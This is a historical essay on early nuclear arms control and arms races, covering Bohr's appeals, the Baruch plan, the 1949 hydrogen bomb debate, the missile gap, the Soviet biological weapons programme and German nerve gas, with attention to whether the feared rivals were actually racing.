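The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the best-known attempt to persuade Allied leaders to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin talks on international control. He made his case to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August.

Bohr's argument depended on timing. While the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were still allies and nobody had a bomb, Stalin might take an offer of joint control as a sign of good faith. Once the Americans had a bomb, the same offer would look like a threat or a trick to keep their monopoly. Bohr also hoped that a danger to everyone would give the powers a reason to cooperate. In his memorandum to Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how inspections would work or what would happen to existing factories.

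Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt accepted Bohr's case for openness with the Soviet Union. Churchill said Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but Zaidi and Dafoe think he mainly convinced the president that he might be a security risk.

Niels Bohr tried again in June 1950 with an open letter to the United Nations. By then both the United States and the Soviet Union had bombs, so he could no longer argue for telling the Soviets about the bomb before it took them by surprise. He called instead for an "open world" in which people and information could cross borders freely, because he thought countries that hid their affairs from each other would never trust each other over weapons. The Korean War began about two weeks later.

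In June 1945, James Franck and six colleagues at the Chicago laboratory had applied similar reasoning to the use of the bomb. The Franck Report argued that a country that built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning would have trouble persuading anyone that it wanted to abolish such weapons. Franck and his colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb to observers from other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They expected the American lead to last only a few years, since foreign physicists already knew the basic science.

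Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, did not support a direct approach to the Soviet Union until after Hiroshima. He had earlier wanted to trade atomic information for concessions, including a more liberal Soviet government, but he gave that up in his memorandum of 11 September 1945. In it, he warned that Soviet distrust would grow if the Americans negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He proposed an agreement in which the Soviets would not develop a bomb, and the United States and Britain would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use their own bombs.

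Zaidi and Dafoe find this proposal poorly thought out because it included no safeguards or penalties. Some officials who discussed it thought Stimson wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets. Stalin would have had to rely on an American promise while the United States kept its weapons, which would have been a lot to ask even of a trusting ally.

### Would it have changed Stalin's decision?

Bohr, Franck and Stimson all thought that Soviet distrust depended partly on how the Americans behaved. Stalin had many other reasons for distrust, and by 1945 he was well informed about the bomb. Soviet agents had reported that the first test would take place on 10 July, six days before it actually did.

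At the Potsdam conference later that month, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not say it was atomic, although his advisory committee had recommended telling Stalin about the project. Witnesses disagree about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered him saying he hoped the Americans would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary remembered him saying thank you, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. Three Soviet officials at the conference later recalled Stalin saying, in effect, that the Soviet project would have to speed up.

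Truman's vagueness therefore protected nothing. It probably confirmed to Stalin that his allies were still trying to keep him in the dark.

The bombing of Hiroshima, however, does seem to have surprised Stalin. Holloway has seen no document showing that Soviet intelligence knew of the plan to bomb Japan. Stalin brought forward his attack on Japanese forces by 48 hours because he feared the war would end before he could claim the territory Roosevelt and Churchill had promised him. This gives some support to the Franck Report, which was mainly about the danger of using the bomb without warning. But a demonstration on a barren island would also have proved that the bomb worked, and Stalin might have started his crash programme anyway.

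Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began writing *Stalin and the Bomb* but had changed his mind by the time he finished. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans said, and finds it hard to imagine Stalin treating the weapon as a common threat. Stalin might even have taken a frank disclosure to mean "We have something you don't have". Holloway still thinks Truman should have spoken plainly at Potsdam, because doing so might have weakened the bomb's "poisonous legacy" for US-Soviet relations.

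Stalin's plans after the war support this judgement. He expected another great war in twenty or thirty years, perhaps after Germany and Japan had recovered, but he did not expect an American attack soon. He invested in rockets, radar and jets as well as the bomb. Reassurance in 1945 about American intentions would have done little to change such long-term plans. Stalin also believed that the Americans would use the bomb to put political pressure on him, and he was determined not to look frightened. He was partly right, since James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped to use the bomb in that way.

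Nobody can be sure whether openness would have prevented the arms race, because neither government tried it. Holloway notes that between Hiroshima and June 1946 the American and Soviet governments held no real discussion of what the bomb meant for them. They talked only about setting up a United Nations commission for later negotiations.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a government power company, to study international control. Oppenheimer led the experts who did most of the drafting. They concluded that inspection alone would not work, because if countries ran their own uranium plants, inspectors would always be trying to tell peaceful work from preparations for a bomb.

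Their plan, published in March, would have given that work to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would have owned the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility, while countries could still have operated power plants with fuel it supplied. It would have spread its plants among several countries so that no country would get all of them if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

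The plan relied on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with other forms of the same element so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised this as impractical, and it never worked well enough. The plan also let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage and set no date for the country to stop making them.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier popular with conservatives in Congress, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan, so he changed it. He presented his version on 14 June 1946. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a different proposal.

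| | Acheson–Lilienthal plan | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | International authority owns uranium and runs all dangerous work | Authority runs the most dangerous work; private companies can mine and refine uranium | A ban on making or using atomic weapons, under the Security Council |
| American bombs | United States gives them up last | United States gives them up last | United States destroys them within three months |
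| Cheating | No set penalties | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws; the veto stays |

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals on 31 December 1946 by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Since the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council, they had effectively no chance of being adopted.

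The veto got most of the attention, but it mattered less than either side suggested. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious response would be the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat without a vote. Zaidi and Dafoe think the order of the steps was a much bigger obstacle. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources to come first. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, said the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their progress and of their uranium, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

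The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to destroy its weapons before it had any reliable way to find out whether the Soviets were building their own.

A better order might not have been enough, because of what Zaidi and Dafoe call the transparency-security trade-off. Inspection thorough enough to prove that a country is complying may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit. Inspectors who could rule out a hidden Soviet bomb project would have needed access to much of the country and would have learned where to bomb it. The Soviets had some reason to worry about this, because several American generals favoured attacking during the years of American nuclear monopoly, before the Soviet Union could build a bomb.

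Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger than theirs, and they expected to stay ahead for years. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to one with large concessions. Stalin disliked the idea of foreign inspectors and had already started his crash programme.

Stalin's cables do not suggest he was close to agreeing. In November 1946 he let his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, add international inspection to the Soviet proposal, which the Americans had attacked for leaving out control. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, written for the Wilson Center, Holloway explains that Stalin wanted a reasonable-sounding alternative so that the United States would not gain a political advantage. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given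 up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better-informed policy would probably not have saved them. They think success would have required a much more drastic change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far fewer conflicts between the two countries in Europe and Asia. They warn that historians know less about Soviet decisions than about American ones, but the cables and Gromyko's recollection support their conclusion.

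### Existence, progress and method

Stalin found out about the Manhattan Project, but the Americans kept it secret from nearly everyone who might have helped plan for its consequences. Zaidi and Dafoe think this secrecy is a large part of why serious work on international control began so late. Stimson set out the problem for Truman in April 1945, but the few officials who knew about the bomb were also trying to end a war and rebuild Europe.

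Secrecy about the method probably delayed the Soviet bomb, though spies undid much of the benefit. If the spies saved the Soviets one or two years, perfect security would have delayed the first test until 1950 or 1951. A longer monopoly might have helped the United States in a crisis, but Stalin would still have been in power and building a bomb.

Secrecy about progress misled the Americans themselves. Groves usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on an effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore, but the effort was secret, so outsiders could not assess it. Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant had advised in September 1944 that another country could catch up within four years, but security rules made it hard for them to argue with Groves. His confidence made an agreement seem less urgent. Military planners were also guessing.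 A January 1946 plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

The Soviets hid their own progress much better. Weeks before their first test, the CIA estimated that it would most probably take place in mid-1953, according to MiGFlug. Their secrecy may have helped keep the peace, since Zaidi and Dafoe think credible reports of Soviet progress could have strengthened the case for a preventive attack. But it also made the test a shock, and within months American officials were arguing over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb.

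## What did delaying the hydrogen bomb put at risk?

The hydrogen bomb is the clearest historical test of the race objection, because the American government's scientific advisers recommended restraint while accepting that the Soviet Union might go ahead. Whether the Soviets would have copied that restraint is a separate question from whether American restraint would have been dangerous if they had not.

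The Soviets very probably would not have held back while Stalin was alive. But the United States could probably have waited without losing much, because it had far more atomic bombs and would have caught up quickly.

### The advice of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb, which Americans then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding it, so the only limit on the explosion's size is how large a weapon can be carried to its target.

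In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, gave such an effort a better-than-even chance of success within five years. None of the eight members present supported it. They recommended making more material for atomic bombs, developing atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continuing work on "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

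The members disagreed about how firmly the United States should commit to not building the bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". Enrico Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Fermi reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build the bomb if the Soviets did.

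The majority hoped to set an example, but its case did not depend on the Soviets following it. It argued that American work on the hydrogen bomb would not deter them from building their own, and that if they ever used one, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". Fermi and Rabi also thought the existing stockpile was enough. The majority doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. They had one about four years sooner than that, but the argument about reprisals holds regardless of the timing.

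There was some reason to doubt that argument too. Holloway explains in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that in May 1949 a committee told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Still, the prospect of losing seventy cities might deter a government even if it would survive the loss. The Soviets had very little to attack with, since they did not have enough plutonium for a third bomb until the end of December 1949.

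The committee also wanted the government to explain its decision in public. The statement would reveal that the weapon was a serious possibility. It could name deuterium as the main fuel and describe the destruction the weapon would cause, but it would not discuss tritium or how to ignite the fuel.

It is less clear how long the majority would have kept opposing the hydrogen bomb if the Soviets had gone ahead with one. When questioned in 1954, Oppenheimer said the committee had told the commission that its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", and then conceded that the annex he signed contained the word "never". Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed the exchange.

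### The case for going ahead

Edward Teller had been arguing for the hydrogen bomb for years. In an October 1945 letter to Fermi, which Galison and Bernstein quote, he wrote that if the bomb was possible, nobody could prevent it and scientists could only delay it by some years. This is the Pandora's box problem, the worry that someone will make a dangerous invention whatever we do.

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, started the official debate on 5 October 1949 with a memo calling for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which he thought was the way to "stay ahead". Teller, Ernest Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez lobbied the military and Congress, and Senator Brien McMahon sent Truman a 5,000-word brief. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, describes the campaign in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

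The Joint Chiefs persuaded Truman by arguing that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They were determined not to fall behind, though they did not ask for a crash programme.

On 31 January 1950 Truman met for seven minutes with Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed the project. According to an assistant who probably heard the story from Acheson, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said there was no choice. He announced the decision that day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

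Truman's question was a good one, but it only covered whether the Soviets could build the weapon. He also needed to know how long a Soviet lead might last and what Stalin could do with it. The advisory committee had at least offered an answer about what Stalin could do.

Secrecy made that answer hard to check. Truman wanted to hide even that the government was considering the question. George Kennan, who headed policy planning at the State Department, never learned how many atomic bombs the country had, so he could not judge whether they were enough. The committee's members kept quiet outside official channels while the bomb's supporters lobbied, and Rabi later regretted that silence. The secrecy kept little from Moscow, because Soviet scientists already knew about the idea from their own work and from Klaus Fuchs.

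### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb who later became a dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He believed they would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness.

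Sakharov was a junior researcher at the time, so he did not know first-hand what Stalin was thinking, but the dates support him. In June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's announcement, a group that included Sakharov and was led by the physicist Igor Tamm received orders to work on a hydrogen bomb design, according to sakharov.space's *The test of the first Soviet RDS-6s hydrogen bomb*. Espionage helped the early theoretical work, but Soviet physicists developed many of the important ideas themselves, as the Soviet weapons scientist German Goncharov explained in Physics Today's *Thermonuclear milestones* (1996).

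A small theory group costs much less than a full weapons programme, and the Soviet effort became a high priority only in late 1949 or early 1950. An American announcement of restraint might therefore have affected its size, but there is no sign that it would have. Bundy found no evidence of Soviet hesitation, and says that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant gave a solid reason for thinking Stalin would follow their example.

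Fermi and Rabi's proposal was more promising because it called for a commitment from both sides. Bundy develops it into a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Nobody could be confident that a design worked without testing it, and the United States had just detected the first Soviet atomic test from outside Soviet territory. The two governments could therefore have watched for cheating without agreeing to inspections, one of the issues that had divided them in the 1946 talks on international control. Each could have continued theoretical work in case the other broke the agreement.

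Stalin might well have refused a test ban too, and Bundy does not claim otherwise, but the United States would have risked little by proposing one. Nobody presented Truman with that option. Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two he was given, a unilateral halt and a determined effort to build the bomb.

### How long could a Soviet lead have lasted?

Strauss later argued that if the United States had waited for a successful Soviet test, it might never have had time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, checked this claim in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* by comparing the two countries' tests. He made the same case at greater length in his book *The Advisors*.

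These are the main tests in the comparison. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.

| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 megatons | First superbomb design, too bulky to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb, with no fusion |
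| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | About 400 kilotons | Atomic bomb with some fusion fuel |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 megatons | Superbomb that could be adapted for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | A few megatons | First Soviet superbomb |

York dates the last test to 23 November, but the Nuclear Museum gives the usual date of 22 November.

York counts only Mike, Bravo and RDS-37 as superbombs. Their designs matched or resembled the one that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out in 1951, in which a small atomic explosion sets off a separate and much larger fusion charge. Joe 4 was a formidable weapon, though it could not be scaled up in this way and American experts like to say it was not a "true" hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that aircraft could carry Joe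 4 and that it was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb.

York then supposed that the United States had followed the committee's advice in 1950 and that the Soviets had ignored the American example. Joe 4 would have exploded on schedule in August 1953. The United States would already have had King, which was at least as powerful, and it would have responded to Joe 4 with a crash programme of its own.

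The real American programme took about 33 months from Truman's announcement to Mike. York estimates that a programme starting after Joe 4 would have produced a superbomb by April 1956 at the latest (adding exactly 33 months gives May). He thinks it could have been ready as early as September 1955, because computers had improved by 1953 and the booster work would have supplied experimental results.

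| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| Lead | United States, three years | United States, roughly one to three years | Anywhere from two months for the United States to five months for the Soviet Union |

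The two alternatives differ because York thinks Mike helped the Soviets. It proved that a far larger explosion than Joe 4 was possible, and its fallout may have contained clues. Without Mike, he expects they would have needed some years longer. In the worst plausible case, they would have managed without any help and tested on the date they actually did.

The estimate of a five-month Soviet lead is uncertain. Teller and Ulam had their idea during calculations for George, a 1951 test that was itself a response to the first Soviet bomb. If the United States had held back, George might not have taken place, and no one can predict when the idea would have come without it. If the Americans had needed a year longer than York's latest date, the Soviet lead would have been about seventeen months.

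Even that would probably not have been a disaster. As York points out, it usually takes several years to go from a first test to a large stockpile, and the United States had more capacity to produce weapons. It would also have had its atomic bombs throughout, including 500-kiloton ones like King. The Soviets would have needed to turn a short lead in testing into the ability to destroy those forces, and it is hard to see how they could have done that so quickly.

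The political risk was larger. Bundy accepts York's technical argument but thinks any president who had chosen restraint would have suffered badly after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. In 1953 it would have been hard to persuade the public that Joe 4 was not really a hydrogen bomb. A president had strong reason to worry about this, but the harm would have fallen mainly on the president, whereas the Joint Chiefs had warned of harm to the country.

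York also saw a possible benefit in delay. It might have left the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. York put the chance of an agreement well below 50 percent, but thought that chance was worth a small risk.

### The proposal to postpone the first test

In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament, with Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush among its five members. The panel made one more attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb by proposing to postpone Mike, the first test, and Bush took the idea to Acheson. Bundy praises Bush for seeing that a test ban had to come before the first test, but Bundy was not neutral. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* records that the panel decided to seek him as its executive secretary.

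The panel argued that a successful test would spur the Soviets, partly by proving that the weapon was possible. It thought the American lead in atomic bombs made the risk of a delay acceptable. Hydrogen bombs might leave the United States worse off, because America and its allies had more large cities for an enemy to attack. Bush added that Truman, who was about to leave office, should not commit the next president to a more dangerous world just before an election.

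Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan at the State Department, replied that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. He also doubted that the United States could always detect tests from a distance. These objections were reasonable against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay of a few months. Acheson and the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, dismissed the proposal in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers about it. Truman never saw the proposal. The Mike test went ahead on 1 November, and Stalin died four months later.

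The panel also warned that Soviet scientists could learn about the design from Mike's fallout. This was possible in principle, because debris can show whether an explosion involved fusion, and even whether the fission and fusion began close together or apart, according to History News Network's *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*. A separate fusion charge was the central feature of the new design. In 1990 Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued that Soviet scientists had learned the secret from the fallout, and could not have learned it from Fuchs because the design he knew about did not work.

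*On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov, 1996) gave the Soviet designers' response. The evidence now leans against Hirsch and Mathews, because Soviet equipment was probably not good enough to collect and analyse the debris. Sakharov recalled gathering boxes of fresh snow after the test to look for traces, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake. Soviet participants say they discovered the two-stage design in 1954, more than a year after Mike. They would probably have found it sooner if the fallout had revealed it.

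The Mike test may still have helped the Soviets by showing them that a much bigger explosion was possible. But if its fallout taught them nothing, York has less reason to think they would have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the test. That makes his worst plausible alternative more likely, in which the Soviets test in November 1955 and the Americans perhaps a few months later.

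## How often is the feared rival really racing?

When Truman asked in January 1950 whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, they were already working on one. At other times governments have armed themselves against rivals that were doing much less than feared. Some critics of technology races argue from these episodes that nobody should call for a crash program without being highly confident that the rival has one too. They say that able, well-meaning experts convinced themselves they were in a desperate race, and that this mainly made dangerous weapons arrive sooner.

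This argument concerns the first premise of the race objection, that the rival is trying to build the technology and is able to. Besides Germany's abandoned atomic bomb, its main examples are the American "missile gap" of the late 1950s and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s. The missile gap is good evidence for the argument, but the biological weapons programme is much weaker evidence. Governments have also failed to notice rivals that really were racing.

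### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials feared that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground, and the bombers carried most of the country's nuclear weapons.

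What a Soviet attack could achieve depended heavily on the exact number of missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) calculated that about 50 launchers could put a warhead over each of the 25 main American urban areas. About 100 would give the Soviets a moderate chance of severely damaging the bomber bases. With only a few, they could kill millions but could not prevent retaliation.

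The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". CIA analysts accepted this as fact a few months later, according to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Soviet secrecy made the claim hard to check. The Soviets moved missile equipment at night, disguised the addresses on missile workers' telegrams, and would not print test site names that already appeared in Western newspapers.

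The American agencies had little evidence, so they disagreed widely about how many launchers the Soviet Union would have. The table shows their forecasts, including those for 1963 in a CIA paper of May 1961.

| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force, earlier forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, earlier forecast | Between 50 and 200 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, earlier forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
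| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| What the agencies later found | 4 in the field, plus the test range | 105–120 (in October) |

The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. It also stood to gain the most from high estimates, because it would operate most of the missiles and bombers that Congress funded in response. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest estimates. All three services overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in 1961.

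The June 1961 estimate shows how the mistake persisted. The analysts admitted that they had no conclusive evidence of missiles in the field, and they reached their figure of 50 to 100 partly by allowing for sites they had probably missed. A footnote cited a source who had heard Soviet officers dismiss claims of hundreds of missiles as "idle talk", although the officers expected to have hundreds eventually.

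As Bird and Bird point out, the agencies needed to prove a negative. Finding one missile base would confirm that the Soviets had missiles, but showing that they had few required pictures of nearly everywhere the missiles might be. American U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the country for that. In August 1960, the first fully successful satellite in the Corona programme took more usable pictures than all 24 U-2 flights over the Soviet Union combined. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

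By September the agencies had cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They did not settle on four in 1961, although accounts of the missile gap often say that they found exactly four Soviet missiles, against about forty American ones. Four is probably the right number for launchers in the field, but it appears in a 1963 estimate, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963).

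The Air Force rejected even the September figure and still believed the Soviet Union had had about 50 launchers in mid-1961. One of its reasons, printed in the U.S. State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". This was poor reasoning, because a bluffing country also behaves aggressively.

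The critics are right that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour, but the Soviet Union was still racing, several years behind where the Americans had feared. It already had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The analysts thought that in about 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their first ICBMs, which were huge and awkward to handle, and to hurry the development of a better one. The September forecast of 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 turned out to be about right.

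It is hard to say how much of the American build-up came from the mistaken forecasts. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. The CIA talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis more to those successes than to the forecasts, though the CIA had an interest in saying so. The United States would certainly have built some ICBMs anyway, but it did not change course when it learned that the forecasts were wrong. It had more than 800 ICBMs by 1965 and 1,054 by 1967, and the Soviet Union overtook it around 1970.

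The "bomber gap" was an earlier and simpler mistake. In the mid-1950s American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have many hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet. The Soviets put most of their effort into missiles instead. In October 1963 they still had only about 180 to 205 heavy bombers and tankers, and many of these could not reach the United States and return without refuelling.

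### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. At the end of 1971 the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). A few months later both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons. They had removed a provision for on-site inspections from Britain's draft of the treaty.

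People who warn about mistaken races say that the Soviets cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army gave them reason to think so by feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent kept telling the Soviets that the United States had a secret offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

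These messages probably didn't make much difference. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, thought the deception might have led to a large increase in anthrax work, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book, says more cautiously that the deception may have strengthened something the Soviets already believed. Two years after the book came out, Leitenberg drew on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists to conclude that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

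The surviving evidence cannot settle the question. The Soviet documents that Leitenberg has seen never mention the American messages, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. But the programme's history counts against the mistaken-race explanation. It began in 1928, when no other country had one. The weapons it produced could not reach the mainland United States, so their likely targets were Europe and China. A small group of senior scientists, generals and officials also had a strong interest in keeping it going.

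The episode gives some support to the race objection instead, because the Soviet Union sped up its programme after the United States stopped. By the end of the 1980s the Soviet programme had 40 to 50 facilities, and in the run-up to a war it could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. Western governments knew little about it until the director of one of its laboratories defected in 1989. But American restraint does not seem to have harmed the country much, because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

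The Soviet Union's own citizens suffered more. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the accident to illustrate the danger of developing such weapons at all, although it misdates the accident to 1982.

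The United States also helped the Soviet programme by being careless with its technical secrets. Publishing how to build a weapon is unsafe even after a country has given the weapon up. In the 1960s and 1970s the Defense Department released technical details of its biological bomblets, and one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design.

### Did silent journals deter Hitler from using nerve gas?

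A mistaken belief about a rival can also encourage restraint. In December 1936 the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered tabun, the first nerve gas, while looking for new insecticides. Nerve gases are far deadlier than the gases of the First World War. Germany was producing tabun in quantity by 1942. The Allies had no equivalent and did not understand what Germany had until they captured its stocks in April 1945.

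According to a popular story, German officials noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on chemicals related to nerve gas. They concluded that the Allies had nerve gas too and would retaliate with it. If the story is true, they made the same inference that Georgy Flerov made from missing papers on fission, but they were wrong.

The best first-hand evidence is the testimony of Otto Ambros, a chemist who managed German production of the nerve gas tabun, before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He described a meeting in May 1943 at which Hitler asked what the other side was doing and said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros told him that it was probably known abroad, because a description of tabun had appeared in print in 1902 and inventors had patented sarin, another nerve gas. He added that other countries could soon copy the gases and make much larger quantities.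 His reasons came from papers and patents that anyone could read, and he did not mention journals going silent.

The link to the silent journals seems to be a later guess. von Hippel (2022) suggests only that Ambros may have misread a gap in American journals, left when military censors held back work on the insecticide DDT, which the Germans already knew about. Kirby, in *Nerve Gas*, says that the Germans misread British censorship of pesticide research. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports a different explanation from the chemist Frank Dinan, that Ambros exaggerated what the Allies could do. Ambros was on trial when he told his story, so he had good reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of gas warfare.

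Hitler's advisers probably overestimated the Allies, which probably made them more cautious. But Germany had other reasons not to use nerve gas. The Allies had large stocks of older gases and had threatened to retaliate with them, and their bombers could reach German cities more easily than German bombers could reach theirs. Ambros also told Hitler that Germany had less than half the amount its generals wanted of most gases.

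Even if the story were true, it would show only that an overestimate can discourage a country from using a weapon it already has. The same overestimate might well encourage a country without the weapon to build one.

### Rivals that governments underestimated

The best-known case of a rival being further along than expected is the Soviet atomic bomb, which came years earlier than the CIA and General Groves had predicted. Americans who wanted to race and those who wanted an agreement would both have argued differently if they had known how close the Soviets were.

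South Africa secretly built six atomic bombs, which President F. W. de Klerk disclosed in 1993, after his government had dismantled them. Other governments had been suspicious since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but they did not know how far South Africa had got. Its neighbours did not start their own nuclear programmes. This is only weak evidence that hidden weapons are unlikely to set off a race, because countries such as Angola and Mozambique could not have built a bomb.

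South Africa's motives also show that not every secret programme is a race. Its leaders feared Soviet influence in southern Africa and the Cuban troops in Angola. They meant to reveal the bombs in a crisis so that Western governments would step in. They built only a handful and gave them up when the Cold War ended. An outsider who discovered in 1985 that South Africa was building bombs could easily have misjudged what it would do next.

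### When suspicion leads to war

A government that suspects a rival of arming in secret may attack instead of racing. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) uses a formal model to explain why secrecy makes this more likely. Suppose a weak country is considering building a bomb, and a stronger rival would rather fight than let it succeed. If the rival is sure to see the work begin, the weak country knows that starting would bring an attack, so it does better not to start, and there is no war. But if the weak country might finish the bomb unnoticed, it has a reason to try, and the stronger country has a reason to attack on suspicion alone.

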